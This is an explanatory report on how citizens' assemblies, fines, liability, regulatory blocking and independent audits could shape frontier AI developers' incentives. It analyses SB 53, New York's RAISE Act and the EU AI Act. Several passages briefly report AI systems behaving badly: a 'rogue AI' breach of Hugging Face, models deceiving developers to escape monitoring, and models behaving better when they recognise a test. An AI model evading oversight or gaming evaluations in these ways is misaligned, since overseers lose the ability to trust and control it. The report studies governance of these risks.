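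Following this advice could make a company more money, since an approval button might persuade customers to trust an agent with their bank account. The forum therefore provides little evidence of whether companies would accept advice that hurt their profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part, though the lab says more companies are joining its 2026 forum.

### How much power did the public get?

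Ovadya and colleagues grade the transfer of authority on a scale they call the Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| **L0** | Nothing, because the company decides alone |
| **L1** | Gives advice on a question the company chose, which the company can interpret as it likes |
| **L2** | Writes a usable decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
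| **L3** | Makes a decision the company cannot veto, provided it is feasible and within the agreed subject |
| **L4** | Starts automatically when a set event occurs, such as a new model nearing release, and binds the company |
| **L5** | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

Collective Constitutional AI reaches L1, the grade Ovadya and colleagues also give it. It gets past L0 because the public's statements shaped a real model. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for merging, rewording and accepting or rejecting those statements, but the researchers made many of these choices as they went along. Anthropic also never promised to use the result in a product, and a binding promise to do so, along with such rules, could have raised the grade to L3. The process falls short of L4 because nothing obliged Anthropic to consult the public again, and of L5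 because the organisers designed it themselves.

A higher level isn't always better, because a binding promise to follow a poorly informed vote could do harm. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including how representative, informed and transparent it is. Participants in this experiment voted alone, without hearing from experts or each other.

The other trials score no higher.

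| Trial | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's grants** | No transfer | The teams tested methods and had no decision to make |
| **OpenAI's survey** | L1 | Internal reviewers chose which changes to adopt |
| **Stanford's company forums** | L1 | The results inform companies, which decide what to do |
| **Snohomish County** | L1 | The council agreed only to consider the advice |
| **Swiss assembly** | L1 at most | The proposals inform debate, and no authority has to act on them |

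Meta has given up more control to its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up. Ovadya and colleagues grade these decisions L4, but the board's broader policy advice only L1. Although the board's members are not a representative sample of the public, it shows that a company can bind itself to outside decisions, at least when each one does it little harm.

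### How advice became binding in Ireland

Ireland's constitution used to ban abortion in almost all cases. In 2016 parliament set up a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a judge, who heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends. In April 2017, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's report and recommended removing the ban. Parliament then passed a bill to hold a referendum, and in May 2018 voters approved the change by 66% to 34%.

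The assembly's vote had no legal force. The result became binding through a referendum, which is the only way to change Ireland's constitution. Parliament had also required the government to respond to each recommendation and, if it accepted one, to give a timetable for a referendum, which made the assembly harder to quietly ignore. Public opinion was already moving towards reform, so the assembly may have affected the timing and details more than the outcome.

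The Swiss and Snohomish assemblies had no comparable next step. An assembly on AI would need one, such as a required vote in parliament or a company rule that stops a release until the board has responded to the assembly. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It repeated the call in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*). The assembly's advice could lead to Irish legislation, but Irish voters cannot decide when a company in San Francisco trains its next model.

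### Do companies consult the public to look good?

By 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned deliberative projects (Malkin and Alnemr 2024, *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*). A sceptic would say the companies gain a reputation for listening while giving up very little, since they choose the question, keep the final decision, and can then tell legislators that the public has had its say. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* notes that the trend began as governments were considering regulation. In its call for applications, OpenAI described the grants as "complements rather than substitutes for regulation of AI by governments".

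The companies' motives are hard to know, but their record partly supports the sceptic. Their trials dealt with how AI products should behave or how to consult the public, and none gave the public power to delay a release. After its experiment, Anthropic went back to writing its constitution internally.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies know more about their systems than governments do and can act faster, so early trials build useful experience. They hope their scale will help outsiders spot companies that exaggerate how much power they have shared. Two of them worked at Meta, and Siu's lab runs Meta's forums, so these defenders have an interest in such projects continuing. But Siu writes that voluntary experiments "aren't enough", because competition and the pace of development often override users' preferences. Companies could answer much of the criticism by announcing, before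 a forum begins, which kinds of results they will adopt, and by explaining every refusal afterwards.

### The power to object

Some critics think consensus is the wrong goal, or an incomplete one. The scoring in Collective Constitutional AI favoured statements that nearly everyone liked, such as a request for respectful answers. A statement like "Do not replace call-centre workers" would probably have divided people and been excluded, however strongly those workers supported it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free from domination only if they can effectively contest decisions made by those with power over them. For AI, that would mean giving people access to the company's evidence, a way to lodge an objection, and someone independent who can reopen the decision.

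Steering AI developers also takes organisation. The Swiss assembly ended after four days, whereas a trade union can return every year to ask what happened to a promise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should study the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour.

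Defenders of assemblies can answer that the best-organised groups are often businesses, and that a lottery reaches people who would never attend a council meeting. The two approaches can also work together. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could review, after the event, whether institutions acted legitimately. A union or patients' group might trigger a review with a petition and present its case, the company would have to reply, and the randomly chosen citizens would then judge the dispute.

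### Cost, speed and expertise

Cost is a weak objection to public deliberation by a frontier developer. Snohomish County paid each participant $500, or $14,500 in total, although staff and organisers cost extra. OpenAI's ten grants totalled $1 million. Cost is a more serious problem for a small county or a poor country.

Speed is a harder problem. Ireland took about 18 months from the assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum, far longer than the few months that usually separate rival AI companies. An assembly could not consider every release from scratch, but it could set limits in advance for officials to apply in an emergency, as *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes. Google likewise sets the rule for its error budget in advance.

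A standing panel would also save time. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes training 100 representative citizens for three months and having them serve for two years. They would select three AI constitutions from a pool that includes some written by frontier developers. These members would know far more than someone who attends for a weekend, but fewer people can spare two years, and AI experts from industry would help write the training materials.

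Members of the public can decide how much of a danger to accept without knowing how to test a model, because specialists can estimate the danger for them. In Snohomish, one group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. The right figure depends on the consequences of an error, since a clumsy email matters much less than a mishandled emergency call. For an unreleased frontier model, the company holds nearly all the evidence, so an assembly would need independent evaluators to avoid relying on the company's account.

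### Which public?

A frontier model can affect people everywhere, but Anthropic consulted only Americans and OpenAI's survey required participants to read English. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that speech-recognition software struggled with Filipino languages, which made it harder to include people who spoke them.

Landemore proposes a global consultation in three stages. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do, and could produce a draft within months. People from different countries would then discuss the draft online. National assemblies and a final global one, perhaps convened by the United Nations, could later amend or replace it. She accepts that the first stage would depend on companies with a stake in the answer, and that their models could distort the results. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*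 that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The final document would have no legal force, but she hopes it would gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of AI development. They think the AI race resembles a stag hunt, a game in which everyone prefers to cooperate but gives up if they expect someone else to defect. Evaluators who are hired by an AI company and use its safety thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides trust.

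Trust alone does not stop a company from racing in the two-company game. The assembly could make a difference as a witness only if something else, such as a fine, had already made rushing less rewarding for a company than being careful when its rival is careful. Governments would have to impose most of that penalty. They would also have to accept the assembly as neutral, and Chinese members in particular would need to be able to disagree with their government without fear of punishment.

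## How can law make cutting corners unprofitable?

A citizens' assembly can recommend a slower pace, but a company that ignores the advice keeps everything it gains by rushing. Legislators can take that gain away. They can make companies disclose what they know about their models, which raises the chance that someone notices a skipped precaution. They can lower the reward for speed by fining companies that break the rules or making them pay for the harm they cause. They can also let a regulator block the training or release of a dangerous model, so that the company gains nothing by rushing it.

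### How large must a fine be?

In the two-company game, a company gains 2 by being fast if its rival is careful (8 instead of 6) and 1 if its rival is also fast (3 instead of 2). A penalty of more than 2 for being fast therefore makes being careful the better choice in both cases.

But regulators miss some violations, and a company will weigh the fine by its chance of having to pay. If G is the gain from cutting corners, F the fine and p the chance of paying it, the law deters the company when pF > G, or F > G/p. With a gain of 2 and a 25% chance of paying, the fine must exceed 8. If the fine is 10, a fast company expects to lose 2.5, which leaves it 5.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one. A careful company still gets more against each, 6 and 2 respectively.

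| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 100% | 2 |

Slow courts weaken fines too. If a point next quarter is worth 0.9 points today and the case takes two years, each point of the fine counts for only 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, when the company decides. At a 25% chance of detection, the fine must then exceed about 18.6 points instead of 8.

The formula treats a company as a single person who decides by calculation. A company publicly found to have broken the law might also lose customers or recruits, which adds to the penalty. But shareholders pay the fine, while the manager who skipped the test may already have collected a launch bonus.

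### Actual fines and actual revenues

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026)). The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on makers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

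| Yearly revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | Highest EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the level above which the state fines apply | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
| $13 billion, roughly OpenAI's in 2025 | 40 minutes | $390 million |
| $400 billion, roughly Alphabet's in 2025 | 79 seconds | $12 billion |

Suppose that a company would gain $200 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and that regulators would catch it one time in four. The fine would have to exceed $800 million to make skipping them unprofitable. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the expected cost is $250,000. Better detection can't close that gap, because a company certain of being caught would still gain far more than it paid. Prosecutors could count several violations in one case, but they would need more than 200 even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine reaches $800 million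 once a company's revenue passes about $27 billion, though a regulator will rarely impose the maximum.

An earlier draft of SB 53 capped fines at $10 million, and the first version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even those fines would have been far too small in this example.

### What California, New York and the EU require

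The table draws on the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Legislators moved the start date of New York's law from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but not its duties for makers of general-purpose models.

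| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025 and fines from August 2026, with extra time until August 2027 for older models |
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
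| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, and register with the state and share the regulator's costs | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect models from theft |
| **Serious incidents** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |
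| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |

Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The American laws make more sense as a way to gather evidence than as a deterrent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the dilemma behind SB 53. If legislators write detailed rules too early, they may lock in bad ones, but waiting could leave people unprotected. So California trusts companies to choose their own precautions, makes them publish the evidence, and gives officials ways to check it. In the game, disclosure raises p. It also lets customers and recruits punish carelessness even when the state does not.

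SB 53 also makes a company's promises enforceable, since a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. The drawback is that this makes strict promises legally riskier than vague ones. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Companies can also still rewrite their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

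The most serious incident of 2026 was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to it, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone is injured or killed, or if the harm is catastrophic. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but not in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The injury requirement leaves out near misses, which are often the best warning, as they were for the space shuttle's O-rings.

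The EU's reporting duty may be wider. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that EU guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as reportable incidents. It is less clear whether the duty would have covered OpenAI's research model, since the company never planned to put it on the market.

New York has only begun to build its enforcement staff. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). From January, a large developer must register to build or offer a frontier model in the state. But registration requires only basic details about the company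 and its owners, and the penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day.

### What the EU code asks about risk culture

The AI Act states its duties broadly, so independent experts drew up a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that its measures are adequate.

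Besides tests and thresholds, the safety chapter asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Suggested signs of this include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, and staff being able to challenge decisions about risk. People who assess risks should have enough independence, and the right incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking. The chapter also suggests anonymous surveys on whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns, and it lists regular use of internal reporting channels as a good sign.

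These are much the same practices that James Reason recommended for airlines, and the code usefully adds staff incentives to what the regulator can examine. An official could reasonably ask whether a safety tester's bonus depends on the launch date. But companies can satisfy most of the list with a presentation and a survey, and Susan Silbey's objection to measuring attitudes applies here too. A list of launches that staff delayed, and what happened to those people afterwards, would be better evidence.

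### Making companies pay for harm

The amount a company owes under liability law grows with the damage it causes, so legislators do not have to guess the right fine. Liability also covers people who never bought anything from the company, so the company has to count harm to them as a cost.

Under US law, a company is generally liable if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers as a result. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. An AI company therefore could not defend a missing safeguard merely by showing that its rivals lacked it too. The paper adds that courts can treat voluntary standards, such as the US government's guide to managing AI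 risk, as evidence of what is reasonable. That gives companies some reason to follow them even without a regulator.

Victims may struggle to prove their case, though. If a criminal uses an AI model to design a virus, the families of the dead must identify the model, then show that its maker was careless and that this carelessness contributed to the deaths. The European Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025. New EU product rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, let people claim for injuries from defective software without proving carelessness, but claimants must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

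### When the harm is too large to pay for

Liability fails in a more basic way when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $1 trillion, and could remove the danger for $2 billion.

| | Expected cost of the accident | Cost of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| **For society** | 1% of $1 trillion = $10 billion | $2 billion |
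| **For the company** | 1% of $50 billion = $500 million | $2 billion |

Prevention is worth it for society, but the company saves $1.5 billion by taking the risk. Larger damages awards would not change this, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers would cover, and they might demand precautions in return, but no insurer is likely to cover $1 trillion.

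The US nuclear industry has faced this problem since 1957, when Congress capped operators' liability for radiation damage at the amount of insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick payment, but the public bears the risk of damage above the cap. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which a federal body certifies companies that document their safety decisions thoroughly, and certified companies get a cap on liability. The cap would weaken deterrence most for accidents with damages just above it. It would have little effect on deterrence for accidents that would bankrupt the company anyway, and for those, certification might be the only part of the arrangement that improves safety.

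A rule that applies in advance does not depend on the company's wealth. If the law requires the $2 billion precaution and a regulator can stop the training run until it is in place, the company cannot skip it and leave other people to bear the losses. But the regulator has to know which precautions work, whereas liability leaves that choice to the engineers who understand the model best. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in 1984 and concluded that liability suits risks that companies understand better than officials do, while rules suit harms that companies cannot pay for or that victims may never take to court.

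Frontier AI has both features, which is a good argument for using both tools. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei argues that liability should not replace regulation, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. If compliance were a complete defence, a company that discovered a danger the rules had missed would have no legal reason to act on it.

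### The power to block a model

If a regulator can block a release, a company must pass a test before it earns anything, so the regulator does not have to find violations afterwards. Suppose a fast company has a chance q of failing the test and earning nothing. Against a careful rival, its expected payoff from speed is 8(1 − q), which is less than the 6 it would get from care once q is above 25%. Against a fast rival that passes, its expected payoff is 3(1 − q), which is less than the 2 it would get from care once q is above one third. A test that stops more than a third of careless models would therefore make care the better choice in both cases, provided that careful models pass.

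Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model or order its maker to withdraw it from the EU market. California and New York have not given their regulators an equivalent power. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban and reduced the fines.

The United States has no such federal law, but the government has acted as if it did. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The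 models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days will probably treat a voluntary review as compulsory. The counterargument is that no statute requires companies to seek permission, and the government has intervened in only a few releases.

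The missing rules may affect a company's incentives more than the label does. A proper licence comes with published conditions, so a company knows which precautions will get its model approved. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. A company that cannot see the standard may conclude that good relations with the White House will help it more than safety tests.

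Amodei argued in June that the federal order should go further and make testing mandatory for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, proposed that governments be able to block or deter dangerous releases, with fines tied to worldwide revenue that rise for repeat offenders. The proposal would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI research as well as to those with large AI revenues. This would close a gap in the state laws, whose main duties don't apply to a well-funded developer that has not started selling anything.

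### Amodei's five principles

In late November Amodei set out a broader plan for federal legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises its five parts.

| Principle | What companies would have to do | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Raises the chance of detection |
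| **Testing and auditing** | Submit models to government agencies or licensed testers, with the government able to block training, internal use or release | Removes the reward for a dangerous model |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have | Raises the chance of detection inside the company |
| **A speed limit** | Wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one | Shrinks the reward for finishing first |
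| **Pacing** | Keep to a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Stops any company from gaining by racing ahead |

The plan goes further than Anthropic's June proposal because it covers models that a company uses only internally. A test before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He has an obvious interest in that safeguard after his company's experience in June, but everyone else would benefit from it too.

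The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own capabilities without human involvement. This is the part of the race that worries him most. Without a limit, the first company to finish a stronger model can immediately use it to develop the next one, so rushing brings both sales and a lead of a few weeks that might grow with every generation.

Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 March. Under the legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests, it could not use the model for capability research until 30 April or 30 May. During the wait, it could still use the model to look for safety problems and, if the model passed the tests, sell it. Forecasters expect such a wait to gain months at most, but because every company would face the same rule, each would have less reason to fear that a competitor was already using its new model to build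 the next one.

The wait would be hard to enforce. It applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by presenting a big advance as a modest one or dividing it into several small steps. Outsiders also cannot easily see which model a company's researchers are using, so without evaluators inside the companies, violations would rarely be detected and fines would have to be very large to deter them. The principles therefore depend on each other, because a speed limit without these evaluators would mostly restrain honest companies.

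On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced several bills based on similar ideas, including SB 27. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that goes to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and require a delay before companies use new models for AI research. Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

### Would the rules serve the companies?

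Established firms can capture regulation by supporting rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, or by getting rules weakened until they restrain no one.

The history of SB 53 fits the second better. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine by 90%, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups opposed it and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

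One of the changes helped smaller companies by raising the revenue threshold for most duties from $100 million to $500 million. That counts against the theory that large developers wrote the law to keep out competitors. But Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the burden of compliance. A large customer might, for example, demand the same safety documents from every supplier.

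The suspicion is more plausible for Amodei's fifth principle, since a uniform pace would keep Anthropic near the top. A limit only on frontier models would avoid this, because companies further back could catch up. A fair test of the leading companies' motives would be whether they support that version.

Capture can also happen without lobbying, because so few people understand the technology. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its authors now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, while another author has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Nothing suggests that this affected their advice. But a regulator's staff may hope for much better-paid jobs at the companies they supervise, which gives them less incentive to be strict. New York at least requires large developers to pay for their regulator, so a company cannot punish it by withdrawing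 the money.

Amodei answers the general charge by arguing that leaving companies alone is worse, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. This is a persuasive argument for binding rules, but it does not settle who should write them. The changes to SB 53 suggest that the industry's influence over the details deserves as much suspicion as its support for regulation.

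### Would China take the lead?

A country that restrains its own developers may give an advantage to countries that do not. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China as well. He would block exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres, and protect models from theft and copying. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

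Export controls can offset a modest slowdown in American AI development. If they delay Chinese developers by as many months as safety rules delay American ones, the gap stays the same. But the controls do nothing to make Chinese developers more careful, and they may make an agreement with China harder to reach. The delay they cause is also limited, so they are less able to offset stricter American rules.

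The same worry arises between American states, where it is easier to address. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its New York customers. The EU can rely on the size of its market in the same way.

### Should federal law override the states?

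Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In 2025 Trump's allies in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, without replacing state rules with federal ones. Amodei called the plan "far too blunt" (Semafor's *The CEO of AI company Anthropic warns against deregulation*), and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules that December, and about a week later New York's governor signed the RAISE Act anyway (PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

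The latest attempt to override state AI laws, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, offers more in return than earlier ones. It would create a federal framework and override state laws on developing AI models for three years (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

State laws so far conflict less than the companies' complaint suggests. New York copied much of SB 53 almost word for word, and both states can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Anthropic would accept a federal law that overrides state laws only if it were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal and left states free to regulate other subjects, such as child safety. Amodei now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. The danger for incentives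 is that Congress could cancel state laws before working out the federal details, which could leave developers under almost no binding rules during some of the fastest years of AI progress.

### Can legislatures keep up?

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The record in California and New York supports the comparison. California's governor vetoed a stronger safety bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The state's first yearly summary of safety incidents will come no earlier than January 2027, and New York's first is due in 2028. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time.

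*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, concludes that legislators should begin with transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Anthropic supported transparency laws but now considers transparency alone insufficient. Legislators can also set the principle and let a regulator adjust the details. New York's office can write rules and add reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, but it can only recommend changes, because legislators removed the attorney general's power to update some definitions by regulation.

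Delegating authority to officials makes the law faster but gives them more discretion, which companies may try to influence. In June, for example, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market within days, far faster than Congress could have, but it did so without public standards that other developers could learn from.

Congress may become more active in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects them to try to regulate AI and Trump to veto the result. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing. If Cohen is right, the strictest American limits on AI development in the next two years are likely to come from the states. SB 27 would let California's government adjust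 its limits over time, so legislators would not need to pass a new law for every generation of models.

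## Who should check AI companies, and who should pay the checkers?

A legal limit on the share of computing power that goes to AI research, like the one in California's SB 27, can work only if somebody outside the company can see how it uses its computers. Fines deter little when regulators rarely discover violations, and a norm between rivals breaks down when cheating stays hidden for long. All three mechanisms depend on independent evaluators. Evaluators' findings deserve more trust if the company cannot choose the evaluators, pay them, limit what they see or edit what they publish.

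### Why a hired checker goes easy

Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients, and one of them fails a safety test. If the auditor reports the failure, that client will hire someone more lenient next year, leaving the auditor with n − 1. If the auditor passes the client anyway, it keeps all n unless a regulator discovers the false report and takes away its licence. If the chance of discovery is c, the auditor keeps n(1 − c) clients on average. The auditor therefore does better by reporting the failure when n − 1 > n(1 − c), which simplifies to c > 1/n.

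An auditor with 15 clients therefore does better by being honest if the chance of discovery is above about 7%. With three clients, the chance must be above 33%. An auditor that specialised in frontier developers would depend heavily on each one, because there are only a handful. But if clients could not replace their auditor, it would lose nothing by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of discovery would make honesty the better choice as long as nobody offered a bribe.

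### Auditing factories in Gujarat

The best evidence that a regulator can change these incentives comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

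| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Average fee** | About 24,000 rupees ($480), from the plant | 45,000 rupees ($900), from a central fund |
| **Rechecks** | None that auditors expected | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |
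| **Readings falsely reported as within the limit** | 29% | About 5% |

The ordinary audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust in chimney gas, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors were usually paid less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so they probably made up some of the readings.

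The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed ones. This is good evidence that the rules made the difference, since better auditors joining the reformed scheme could not explain why the same firms reported differently. It also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to earlier research, that auditors closely involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

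About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants with reformed audits, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the average fall. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

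The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. The parts of the reform also support each other. If a regulator assigned auditors at random but never rechecked their work, a plant could still bribe its auditor. If it rechecked their work but let plants choose their auditors, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. The researchers tentatively estimate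 that the reform brought $7,300 in benefits per plant for $1,300 in costs. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the recheckers began colluding with auditors.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that packaged home loans into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. Many pension funds and other investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so a top rating was worth a lot to the bank. In 2011, the official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's, a leading agency, had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

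Honest mistakes explain part of this failure, since the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to the conflict of interest. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex bonds more accurately than the team responsible for winning business. The other compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

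The agencies' reputations, built over many decades, did not prevent this. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's plan to have a board assign agencies to new bonds, much as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers still generally choose and pay their agencies.

### Could AI audits copy Gujarat?

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into it, and a public body could use the money to pay evaluators a fixed rate. Rechecking would in some ways be easier than in Gujarat, because a second team can test an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. But the regulator in Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, while two AI evaluators can run the same test and disagree about whether the result is dangerous. A model may also behave better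 when it recognises that it is being tested.

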